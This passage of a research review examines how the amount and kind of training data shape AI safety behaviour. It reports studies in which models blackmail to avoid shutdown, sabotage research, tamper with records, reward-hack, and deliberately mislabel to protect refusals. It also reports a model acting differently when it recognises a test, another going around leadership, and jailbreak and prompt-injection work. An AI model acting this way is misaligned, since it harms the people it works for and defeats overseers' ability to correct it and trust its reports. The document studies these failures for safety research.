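| Extra refusals | Llama-3.1, all weights | Llama-3.1, LoRA | Qwen2.5, all weights | Qwen2.5, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 2.4 | 63.6 | 4.5 |
| 256 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 72.4 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 |

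Training on nearly 40 times as many refusals lowered the rate by 26 points in one model and 5 in the other, but neither model was close to safe after full fine-tuning. The training method mattered much more than the number of refusals.

Full fine-tuning was a harsh test, though, because it damaged much more than the model's refusals. After 5,000 harmless examples, the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals scored 28% on a four-option knowledge test, down from 63% and close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA, it still scored 63%, but its harmful-compliance rate reached 31%, so gentler training can also weaken refusals as the amount of harmless data grows.

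*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations. One is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so a model later trained to begin every response helpfully may go on to comply with harmful requests. Another is that refusal depends on a small part of the weights, which later training can easily disturb. Harmless data that resembles the safety data may also do more damage. Guo and colleagues found that the choice of data affects how severe the damage is, but even the 100 harmless examples that should have conflicted least with safety raised harmful compliance above 50%.

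The relative size of the datasets may also affect whether the change lasts. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) finds that further training makes models drift back towards what they learned in pretraining and forget the much smaller alignment dataset. This "elasticity" grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. If it holds for the largest models, the number of examples needed to make a behaviour last could grow with pretraining even when the number needed to produce it does not. The experiments do not yet give a formula for how many examples a lasting change needs.

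Weakened refusals are often easy to restore, which suggests that the model can still recognise harmful requests. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 10 safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero in a model trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did the same for a model trained on 5,000. The benchmark contains only harmful requests, so it would not show whether the repaired models had also started refusing harmless ones, as Xie and colleagues' model did after 10 examples.

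Starting the Llama model's response with an apology, without further training, cut harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version trained with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version trained with 10,000. The larger refusal dataset apparently had a lasting benefit that the ordinary test did not show.

Harmful training data may damage a model's refusal behaviour more deeply. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples weakened the model's use of the internal directions that control refusal and also shifted the directions themselves.

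### Which examples protect refusals?

Mixing safety examples into the later training data is a simple defence, and Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied which examples work best. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. With 50 examples of each kind, clear refusals of harmful requests worked better than safe answers to them, answers to harmless requests or needless refusals. The team then compared clear refusals spread evenly over categories of harm with random samples of safety data. The table shows how often, in percent, the model responded unsafely to prompts designed to get around its safety training.

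| Safety examples | Random choice | Refusals spread over categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Careful selection made 150 examples work about as well as 200 random ones would. By 1,000 examples, the difference between careful and random selection was within the margin of error, probably because a random sample of that size already covers most categories. Both curves fall steeply and then flatten. Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 examples lowered them by less than two percentage points, so more examples of the same kind would probably not have closed the remaining gap.

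Training on harmless data can also make a model refuse less in general, including when a request is truly harmful. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless requests that the models had at first refused, paired with ordinary helpful answers. Responses became substantially more harmful across three models and three benchmarks, although the training data contained no harmful answers. Adding ordinary harmless data only partly reduced the effect.

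The damage depended on whether the model could fit the new data with a superficial rule. In two versions of the experiment, the model initially refused 91% and 94% of the training requests. After training in the first version, it failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests. That figure was only 5% in the second version, where a simple pattern in the training requests let the model learn a narrow exception. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large.

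Ordinary harmless data did comparatively little damage in these experiments, unlike in Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning. Training settings may explain the difference, since LoRA alone sharply reduced the damage from 100 harmless examples. Wang and colleagues' result also matters for efforts to reduce over-refusal, which often train on helpful answers to harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. Such data probably needs to be paired with refusals of similar but harmful requests, so that the model learns which requests to refuse instead of learning to refuse less.

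## Does the kind of safety data matter more than the amount?

Training on 500 filtered DPO pairs worked as well as training on about 1,400 unfiltered ones. In experiments at Anthropic, improving the responses a model learns to imitate had a much larger effect, and it reduced misconduct far more than adding responses did. But the best-known comparison changes several things at once, and a dataset that nearly eliminates one kind of misconduct may leave others in place.

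### Declining a temptation, with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for ways to stop Claude models from misbehaving as agents that use tools such as email without a human directing each step. Their tests were honeypots, invented scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. In one, the model reads company emails showing that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

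The obvious remedy, training on scenarios much like the tests, had little effect. The team used Claude to generate these scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning on them reduced misconduct only to 15%.

The team then changed the responses by adding instructions to Claude's system prompt while it wrote them, for example to be open about uncertainty, to avoid deception and to leave final decisions to humans. The team removed these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the responses. With the best set of instructions, misconduct fell to about 3%. Using 85 million tokens of this data instead of 29 million reduced it to about 1%.

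In both kinds of response, the assistant resisted the temptation, but the explanations differed. In one response written without the extra instructions, an assistant that inspects ship propellers refuses to sabotage a rival system but mostly discusses vessel safety and repair times. In one written with them, an assistant refuses to alter performance data, explains that this would be falsification, and plans to object to the unfair metric through proper channels. The explanations appeared in the visible response because the team had turned off the model's private reasoning.

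In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one conversation, a power grid's cybersecurity architect asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, discusses an earlier accident that cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The assistant has no tools to misuse and nothing to gain. Yet training on 3 million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct in the honeypots to about 1%, as did training on 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts.

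Most of that improvement depended on one editing step. Claude first drafted each piece of advice with guidance from its constitution, Anthropic's published account of how it wants Claude to think and behave, then rewrote the draft to follow the relevant section more closely. Without this rewrite, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less than before training. When the team instead left out an earlier step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full dataset's result.

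### Three variables in one comparison

Kutasov and colleagues describe the advice data as 28 times more efficient because 3 million tokens of it matched 85 million tokens of the other data. However, the two datasets differ in response quality and in how far their scenarios are from the test, as well as in number of tokens. The table separates these variables.

| Comparison | Misconduct, % | Response quality | Distance from test | Tokens |
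|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, plain or reasoned responses | 15 or 3 | Differs | Same | About the same |
| Reasoned honeypots, 29 or 85 million tokens | 3 or 1 | Same | Same | Differs threefold |
| Advice, without or with the final rewrite | 19 or 1 | Differs | Same | Probably similar |
| Reasoned honeypots or rewritten advice | 1 or 1 | Differs | Differs | Differs 28-fold |

The evidence is strongest for response quality. In the first comparison, the scenarios and the amount of data were roughly the same, and repeating some of the runs with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset gave similar results. The rewriting comparison supports the same conclusion with different scenarios. But the extra instructions encouraged honesty and deference to humans as well as explicit reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the explicit reasoning alone made the difference.

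By a rough estimate, cutting misconduct from 15% to 3% with more plain honeypot transcripts, instead of better data, would take about 80 times as much data, or 2.4 billion tokens. This assumes that misconduct follows a power law with no floor and the refitted pretraining exponent of 0.366. The team tested plain transcripts at only one dataset size, so the real curve could be steeper, or it could level off well above 3%.

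The only controlled comparison of amount covers two sizes, too few to establish a scaling law. If the rate follows a power law with no floor, its fall from about 3% to about 1% as the data nearly tripled implies an exponent of about 1, much steeper than for pretraining. But if both rates are rounded to the nearest percentage point, the exponent could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8.

The experiments did not separately test the effect of moving the scenarios further from the test. That would require, for example, 3 million tokens of honeypot transcripts with responses rewritten in the same way as the advice. Without the final rewrite, the advice did slightly worse than the plain honeypot transcripts, though with about a tenth of the tokens. Moving the scenarios further away was therefore not enough on its own, and the 28-fold gain could come mostly from better responses.

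### Stories and documents about good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text that contains no requests to an assistant. Some of it discussed the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts, and some was fiction about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was written to target the honeypots. They trained on this text before fine-tuning on conversations. Model spec midtraining follows the same order, using documents about intended conduct to shape what models learn from later examples.

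Even 14 million tokens of stories reduced misconduct significantly. More than 300 million tokens of varied documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and a mixture that emphasised positive stories lowered it from 65% to 19%. These rates are not comparable with the 22% in the earlier experiments, because they cover only blackmail and the starting model had received only general fine-tuning.

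The amount of data had a clearer effect for documents than for transcripts. Blackmail kept falling as the document collection grew to 350 million tokens, the largest size tested. The smaller collections were not random samples of the larger ones, so differences in content may explain some of the trend, although the team expects this effect to be small.

In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Adding the stories changed both the mixture and its size, so another 30 million tokens of ordinary documents might also have helped. The team doesn't know what made the stories effective. Many showed characters setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, but any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

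Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) controlled for the amount and format of the data in *Constitutional adapters*. They used nearly identical methods to generate two collections of about 18,000 documents and 45 million tokens each. One drew on Claude's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work that didn't cover values. Both contained advice conversations and stories, but no harmful requests. They used each collection to train LoRA weights or similarly small additions for open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

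In the main experiments, on a 4-billion-parameter model, the constitution data made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, while the handbook data made it less resistant. When attacks were spread over several turns of conversation, the constitution data increased their failure rate by about 15 percentage points. Subtracting the handbook's effect from the constitution's doubled that gain to about 30 points, but also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. The effects on three other model families were somewhat smaller and less consistent.

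Lowet and Kurzeja had first tried training on harmful requests, contrasting jailbreaks that failed with ones that succeeded, but this generalised poorly to new jailbreaks. As with the advice data, examples less similar to the test worked better than more similar ones, but the examples also differed in other ways.

A large collection of documents can also backfire. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws in their tests. They hoped that a model with this view would not become misaligned in other ways when it later learned to cheat on coding problems. The model did describe reward hacking favourably and defended this view when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined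 measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents.

A short instruction in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case did prevent the wider misconduct. Documents could also steer the model when they introduced a new association, such as one between reward hacking and a particular ethical stance. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents do not easily override an association the model already has. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their data to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

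### Do better methods use more data?

A much broader study found little connection between the size of a training set and its results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research ten alignment failures, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, the agents designed training methods and tested them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per method. A method's score was how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, combined across several benchmarks.

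The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and the team could recover the size of the main training set for 1,449 of them. The median size ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. For seven of the ten failures, the rank correlation between size and score was between −0.12 and +0.11, so methods with more data did not score noticeably better.

The other three correlations were positive. For power seeking, the correlation was 0.64, and average size rose from 286 examples in the lowest-scoring tenth of methods to 530 in the highest. For hallucination, it was 0.66, but average size was 2,730 in the lowest tenth and 2,845 in the highest, a difference too small to matter. For reward hacking, it was 0.44, based on only 34 methods.

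The team points out that this evidence is observational. The agents chose how much data to use, and their better methods also differed in training objective, filtering and settings. The dataset sizes come from the agents' descriptions of their methods, which may not match what the code did. The results therefore don't rule out that adding data to a fixed method would help.

The narrow range of dataset sizes is another reason for caution. With the pretraining exponent of 0.366, the difference in dataset size between the worst and best hallucination methods would change the reducible error by only 1.5%. The difference for power seeking, the one clear case in which better methods used more data, would change it by only about 20%. Other differences between methods could easily hide effects that small. The analysis shows that agents found better methods without using much more data, but it provides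 little evidence about what ten times more data would do.

In one case, the training objective mattered more than either the kind or the amount of data. The team repeated the search for sycophancy methods but restricted the agents to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The best method closed 4.5% of the gap when agents could construct almost any data, and 6.0% when they could use only public datasets. Allowing one extra training term, which compares the model's predictions with those of a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%. With no restriction on the objective, the best method closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from one search on one small model, so the difference between 4.5% and 6.0% may be chance, but the extra term had a much larger effect.

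A small dataset also worked well on a more capable model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 searched for data to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples and brought the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The score is probably inflated, because the agent tried more than 50 solutions and optimised for the same kind of audit that produced it. The audit also covered only the ten failures, and the team did not check whether the improvement would persist through further reinforcement learning.

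### Many failures or different failures?

If adding similar examples brings little benefit, adding different ones may help more. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) using latent adversarial training, in which a developer alters a model's activations to make it comply with harmful requests, then trains it to refuse despite the alteration. Each alteration shifts the activations in one direction and simulates one way safety training might fail.

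Earlier versions usually trained against one direction at a time, so training repeatedly exposed the model to much the same kind of failure. The new method finds many directions at once and rewards them for changing the model's behaviour in different ways. Some directions made the model answer in another language, while others made it play a role or respond with code.

The team compared four versions of the training on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, keeping everything else the same. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals fitted the training data fastest but left the model most vulnerable. Training against one direction aimed at a fixed harmful response helped somewhat. Training against 512 directions helped much more, and using only the 64 most dissimilar of them worked as well as using all 512.

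The number of directions still mattered up to a point. In a separate test, robustness improved substantially between 16 and 64 directions, then changed little up to 512. The comparison also had no version with 64 similar directions, so it can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of number. It shows only that another 448 directions helped little once training included 64 very different ones.

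The benefit was especially clear for an attack that hides harmful requests in code. Before training, the Qwen model's average harmfulness score on this attack was 23.3 out of 100. Four earlier methods lowered it only to between 18.9 and 20.2, while the new method lowered it to 6.3. The improvement was smaller for an attack that uses other languages, where the earlier methods already worked fairly well.

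Kutasov and colleagues found a similar but smaller benefit from varying the setting of ordinary training data. Nearly all the safety data for the Claude 4 models came from conversations without tools, which they think largely explains why the models misbehaved as agents. In a later experiment, they kept the users' harmful requests the same but added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts. The tools were useless for the requests and the model never had to act on its own, but its behaviour in the honeypots still improved faster during reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore make safety data cover more settings without writing new requests.

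### Does good conduct carry over to other situations?

Training on data that resembles a test can raise the test score much more than it improves the behaviour the test is meant to measure. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on honeypot transcripts reduced misconduct in the honeypots but not in separate automated audits. In an older version of those audits, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall misconduct score, ahead of the model trained on 85 million tokens of honeypots.

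Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same problem. Anthropic had trained it on honeypots like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. Part of Sonnet 4.5's good score seems to depend on recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated.

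The automated researchers had the same difficulty. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Methods that had to improve several benchmarks at once did improve results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

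Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of misconduct in models from six companies. In one scenario, an agent objects to an experiment its team has approved. In another, a company founder asks for help that would hide a suspicious payment to himself. In a third, a model must judge whether another model obeyed its operator. The other model has refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label is "non-compliant", but the prompt includes a warning that developers will use this label to train future models not to refuse. The table gives the results for each type of misconduct.

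| Misconduct | Claude models | Other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaging the experiment | None | Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 20 |
| Tampering with financial records | 0 to 8 of 20 runs | 0 to 20 of 20 runs |
| Giving the wrong label | 62% to 86% of labels | 1% to 14% of labels |

Only the Claude results are relevant to Anthropic's training data, which the company has used in every released model since Opus 4.5. Claude models did comparatively well on the first two kinds of misconduct, although they interfered with the experiment without permission in 2 to 13 of 20 runs, depending on the model, but told the team. Opus 4.8 tampered with financial records in 1 run of 20, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20.

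The Claude models did much worse at labelling, apparently to protect refusals they judged to be right. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. The rate fell to 3% when the prompt instead said that developers would use the label "compliant" to discourage the behaviour, although the transcripts and correct labels were the same. In another scenario, leadership told Opus 4.5 to drop its objection to a misleading safety claim. Opus 4.5 then gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her write a public question about the claim to researchers at other companies.

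These cases suggest a possible weakness in teaching ethical reasoning. A model that has learned to weigh the consequences of its actions may also be more willing to deceive or bypass people when it thinks the consequences justify it. Lynch and colleagues did not test whether the training data had this effect. They deliberately searched for failures, adjusted scenarios to particular models, and chose transcripts for the labelling task that involved values Claude models tend to defend. The rates therefore can't be used to rank the companies' models, and the same models might behave differently in real use. To find out whether data about ethical reasoning helps or hurts, researchers would need to run these scenarios on two models that differ only in whether they were trained on it.

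## Can documents read before fine-tuning replace missing examples?

Fine-tuning examples never cover every situation, and the same examples often fit several rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant in the training data that prefers cream cheese to Brie. It may favour affordable things, American things, or just that cheese. Where the examples leave this open, the model's behaviour depends on tendencies it learned earlier in training. *Alignment Pretraining* calls these tendencies the alignment prior, meaning the mix of good and bad behaviour that a pretrained model produces when prompted to act as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. If documents can change this prior, they might partly replace the missing examples.

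Li and colleagues tested this on two copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained one copy on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for America. They then trained both copies on the same conversations expressing those preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

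Probability theory offers a simple account of why this works:

odds after training = odds before training × how much better the examples fit one rule than the other

Suppose the documents raise the odds of the affordability rule to 9 to 1. Cheese examples that both rules predict equally well leave those odds unchanged, however many there are, so the outcome depends on the documents. But if the assistant picks an expensive American product in one example, and that choice is 20 times less likely under the affordability rule than under the other rule, the odds fall to 9 to 20. A second such example lowers them to 9 to 400. Language models do not actually do this calculation, but the calculation predicts that documents will matter a great deal when the examples are ambiguous and very little when they are not.

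### Adding accounts of good conduct to pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* compares models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. One version was also trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. Each model was tested on choosing between a good and a bad action in scenarios about deception, power seeking and similar risks. Before post-training, the model without the extra documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model with them 9%. After identical fine-tuning and DPO, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

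Post-training included about 150,000 safety examples and 26,000 safety preference pairs, but these mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic content. Few covered deception or pursuit of power by the AI itself. The documents therefore made up for a shortage of fine-tuning examples on these subjects.

However, the documents covered that subject very thoroughly. The team generated about 2,800 of them for each of 2,671 test questions. Bad choices also fell from 40% to 6% on another 1,503 questions for which the team generated no documents, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. But 880 million tokens of fiction with admirable AI characters, mostly in lower-stakes settings, worked much less well. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail with stories that were not aimed at their tests, so fiction can help. Still, documents may partly move the need for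 coverage to an earlier stage of training instead of removing it.

The timing results are encouraging for developers who already have a pretrained model. Adding 500 million tokens of the documents in the last 1% of training led to 15.2% bad choices after post-training, compared with 13.2% when 5.5 billion tokens were spread throughout training. Using eleven times as much text improved the result by only two percentage points, and the difference may be chance because each condition had only one training run.

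Other evidence makes it less certain that a late start is enough. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added refusals and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, starting 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through training. With ordinary text generation, the models given this data from 20% or 60% were often the safest. After further fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, starting at 0% or 20% worked best. A later start also meant less safety data, so the experiment does not separate the effect of timing from that of amount. It also did not test a start as late as the final tenth of training.

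### Documents that explain the examples

Li and colleagues also tried their method on a more serious problem, models that cause harm to avoid being replaced. They wrote a model spec, a statement of how a model should behave, that explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means. They trained models first on synthetic documents about the spec and then on short conversations that followed it. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning conversations contained no such tasks. The table shows how often, in percent, two 32-billion-parameter models misbehaved.

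| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction tuning only | 68 | 54 |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then the same conversations | 5 | 7 |

The documents accounted for most of the reduction in misconduct for Qwen2.5, but for Qwen3 the conversations alone had already removed most of it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) retested the released models in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* and found an even smaller benefit for Qwen3 than in the original test, with the documents lowering the misconduct rate from 14.0% to 10.7%. For Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 47.9% to 3.3%, so the large effect is reproducible, but only for that model.

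### A shifted curve or a steeper one?

Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Models trained on the documents first did better at every amount of fine-tuning data. They matched fine-tuning alone with about 40 times fewer examples on Qwen2.5 and 60 times fewer on Qwen3. When the examples included written-out reasoning, Qwen3 needed about 10 times fewer.

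These savings could come from different changes to the scaling curve. In one case, the documents make every example worth k ordinary ones:

error = E + B / (kD)^b

On log-log axes, the reducible error then follows a parallel line, shifted sideways, with the same exponent b. In another case, the documents are worth a fixed number of examples, D₀:

error = E + B / (D + D₀)^b

Reading documents before fine-tuning gives the model a head start that matters less as real examples accumulate. The documents could also raise the scaling exponent, which would make the curve steeper.

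The next table shows the reducible error in the first two cases as a share of what plain fine-tuning would leave. It uses the refitted pretraining exponent of 0.366 and invented values that give both cases a 40-fold saving at 1,250 examples.

| Fine-tuning examples | Every example worth 40 | Head start of 48,750 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 26% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 52% |
| 80,000 | 26% | 84% |

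The reported savings are not enough to distinguish these cases. The largest dataset was only 64 times the size of the smallest, so a 60-fold saving must compare the two ends of the range, roughly 1,250 examples with documents against 75,000 without. A 40-fold saving likewise requires a comparison that uses 2,000 examples or fewer with documents. Neither figure shows how many examples the documents would save a developer who already has 80,000.

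On Qwen3 with written-out reasoning, the two curves met at the largest sizes. A head start would produce this pattern, but both error rates were close to zero at those sizes, so the test may have become too easy to show a difference. The experiment also used a single training run at each size, whereas the main results averaged four. It is good evidence that documents shift the curve when examples are scarce, but it doesn't show that documents make the curve steeper.

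Using documents reduces the number of examples needed, but not necessarily the total amount of text. If an example averages 550 tokens, 75,000 examples contain about 41 million tokens, the same as the documents. The method would then mainly benefit developers who find documents easier to produce than good demonstrations.

### When 164 examples outweigh 190 million tokens

Baines and colleagues looked for conditions in which documents fail. In their invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of rules about which crews qualify and who goes first. They trained others on documents about dispatchers who always pick the cheapest crew, or on unrelated text. All the models then had general instruction tuning, followed by training on 8,192 sample assignments in which the right crew under the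 charter was also the cheapest. The researchers tested the models on assignments where it wasn't.

In some versions, the team replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones that revealed a motive. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the charter's crew.

| Text read in midtraining | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the charter | 2% favour the lowest price |
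|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents, 190 million tokens | 90 | 92 | 13 |
| Charter documents, 1 billion tokens | 89 | 94 | 17 |
| Unrelated text | 37 | 77 | 5 |

When the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, the documents determined the outcome. But 164 examples of choosing the cheapest crew reversed it, and using five times as many document tokens did little to prevent this. A model that had read unrelated text instead of the charter documents went from a charter score of 37% to 77% after training on 164 examples that favoured the charter. Those examples contained at most about 200,000 tokens, roughly a thousandth of the 190 million in the documents.

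The 2% mattered more than its size suggests because the other 98% of the assignments fitted both motives. After the change, only the lowest price explained all 8,192. A good learner should abandon the charter on that evidence, as in the cheese calculation. The danger for a developer is that a few careless examples may be the only ones that distinguish a good motive from a bad one.

Asking the model trained on the conflicting examples about its principles would not have revealed the change. Its answers showed about as much knowledge of the charter as the other charter model's, and expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often.

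With ambiguous examples, the effect in a smaller model grew roughly logarithmically with the number of document tokens. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters chose the charter's crew 18% of the time after 1 million tokens of charter documents, 39% after 5 million, 49% after 19 million and 65% after 50 million. With the 2% of conflicting examples, the rate stayed between 7% and 9% at all four token counts. Most results come from one training run, and the scores of the models that read unrelated text ranged from 18% to 29%, so small differences mean little.

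### Why the effect collapses in one setting and only weakens in another

Baines and colleagues also added conflicting examples to the email-agent experiment by replacing some of the good responses with ones that violated the spec. With no such responses, the Qwen2.5 model trained on the documents misbehaved 6% of the time. When 2% of the responses violated the spec, it misbehaved 31% of the time, compared with 65% for a model trained on the same mixture but not the documents. At 20%, its rate reached 67%, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the responses violated the spec.

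Documents therefore still helped when the examples conflicted, but much less than when they agreed. The result probably differed from that of the shipping experiment because of the other 98% of the data. In the email experiment, those examples still demonstrated the intended conduct, and no simple motive explained the whole dataset. The corresponding examples in the shipping experiment gave no reason to prefer the charter to the lowest price.

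The cheese result was less reliable. Documents about affordability might make a model favour cheap things even if it never sees the cheese conversations. To show that documents change what the conversations teach, their effect has to be larger when the conversations follow:

(score with both − score with conversations only) − (score with documents only − score with neither) > 0

Baines and colleagues calculated this for six small models and both values, although they had to reconstruct some of the original data and code. The result was clearly positive in six of the 12 cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in the other five. Their Llama model showed the effect for America but not for affordability. Documents can change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but in models this small the effect is inconsistent.

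### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates

A developer could find and remove a conflict in the data. Missing situations are harder to fix, and they are the main reason to hope that documents can replace examples. The shipping charter has seven rules for choosing a crew. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on assignments that always followed the charter, but only five of the rules affected the choice. All the models learned those five, with or without the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 26% and 37%.

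Much of what the charter documents taught came from examples in another format. About half the documents included a worked sample case, and the gains shrank in both models when the team replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with general descriptions. In a related test with ambiguous examples, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model chose the charter's crew 22% of the time after unrelated text, 37% after documents with no worked cases and 65% after the usual mixture.

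A second experiment shows that fine-tuning may make a model worse at following rules that it read about in the documents but that the fine-tuning examples never show. The team invented a programming language, "Python 4", with unusual rules such as ending each line with two semicolons. The documents described eight rules that the team later tested, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only four of them. The table shows how often, in percent, models used the other four when a problem called for them.

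| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | 48 | 25 | 9 |
| Gemma, 31 billion parameters | 60 | 59 | 24 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion parameters | 75 | 68 | 50 |

More examples of some rules made the models less likely to use the rules that had no examples. The models probably learned to leave those rules out because they were missing from hundreds of solutions. The larger models kept more of the missing rules, but they had also read more documents, so model size may not be the reason.

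The email agent, by contrast, behaved well in situations far from its fine-tuning data. One reason may be that a model that has learned not to put its own survival first can apply that principle to an email account it has never seen. But nobody could work out from five of the charter's rules that a crew with three voyages this week is ineligible, so the model has to remember that rule from the documents and apply it without having practised it. Pretraining data also contains a great deal about why blackmail and betrayal are wrong, but nothing about an invented shipping charter.

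Another comparison by Li and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave models the same five rules alone, with the reasons for each rule, or with more detailed subrules, and kept the amount of training data the same. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. Adding subrules reduced this to 12%, and adding reasons reduced it to 2%. To test the explanation directly, researchers could teach one model both a value and an arbitrary rule, leave both out of fine-tuning, and measure how well each carries over.

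### How much survives further training?

Most of these experiments used far less post-training than a commercial model receives. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, on about 340 million tokens of the *Alignment Pretraining* documents, then gave it reasoning training on maths, code and other questions, with no safety data. On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, good documents still led to better answers than no documents, and documents about misbehaving AIs led to worse ones. On most conversation tests, however, good and bad documents had similar effects, and both did at least as well as no documents. On tests of the model as an agent, the averages did not differ significantly.

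If documents about bad behaviour help as much as documents about good behaviour, the benefit may come from making AI safety a more prominent topic for the model rather than from the example the documents set. The original two-choice questions were too similar to the documents to reveal this limit.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect in the shipping experiments. When Baines and colleagues used it instead of supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments, the charter documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points. Models that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that a 20-billion-parameter model trained to follow a set of rules, partly through documents, still learned to break them when later training rewarded it for doing so.

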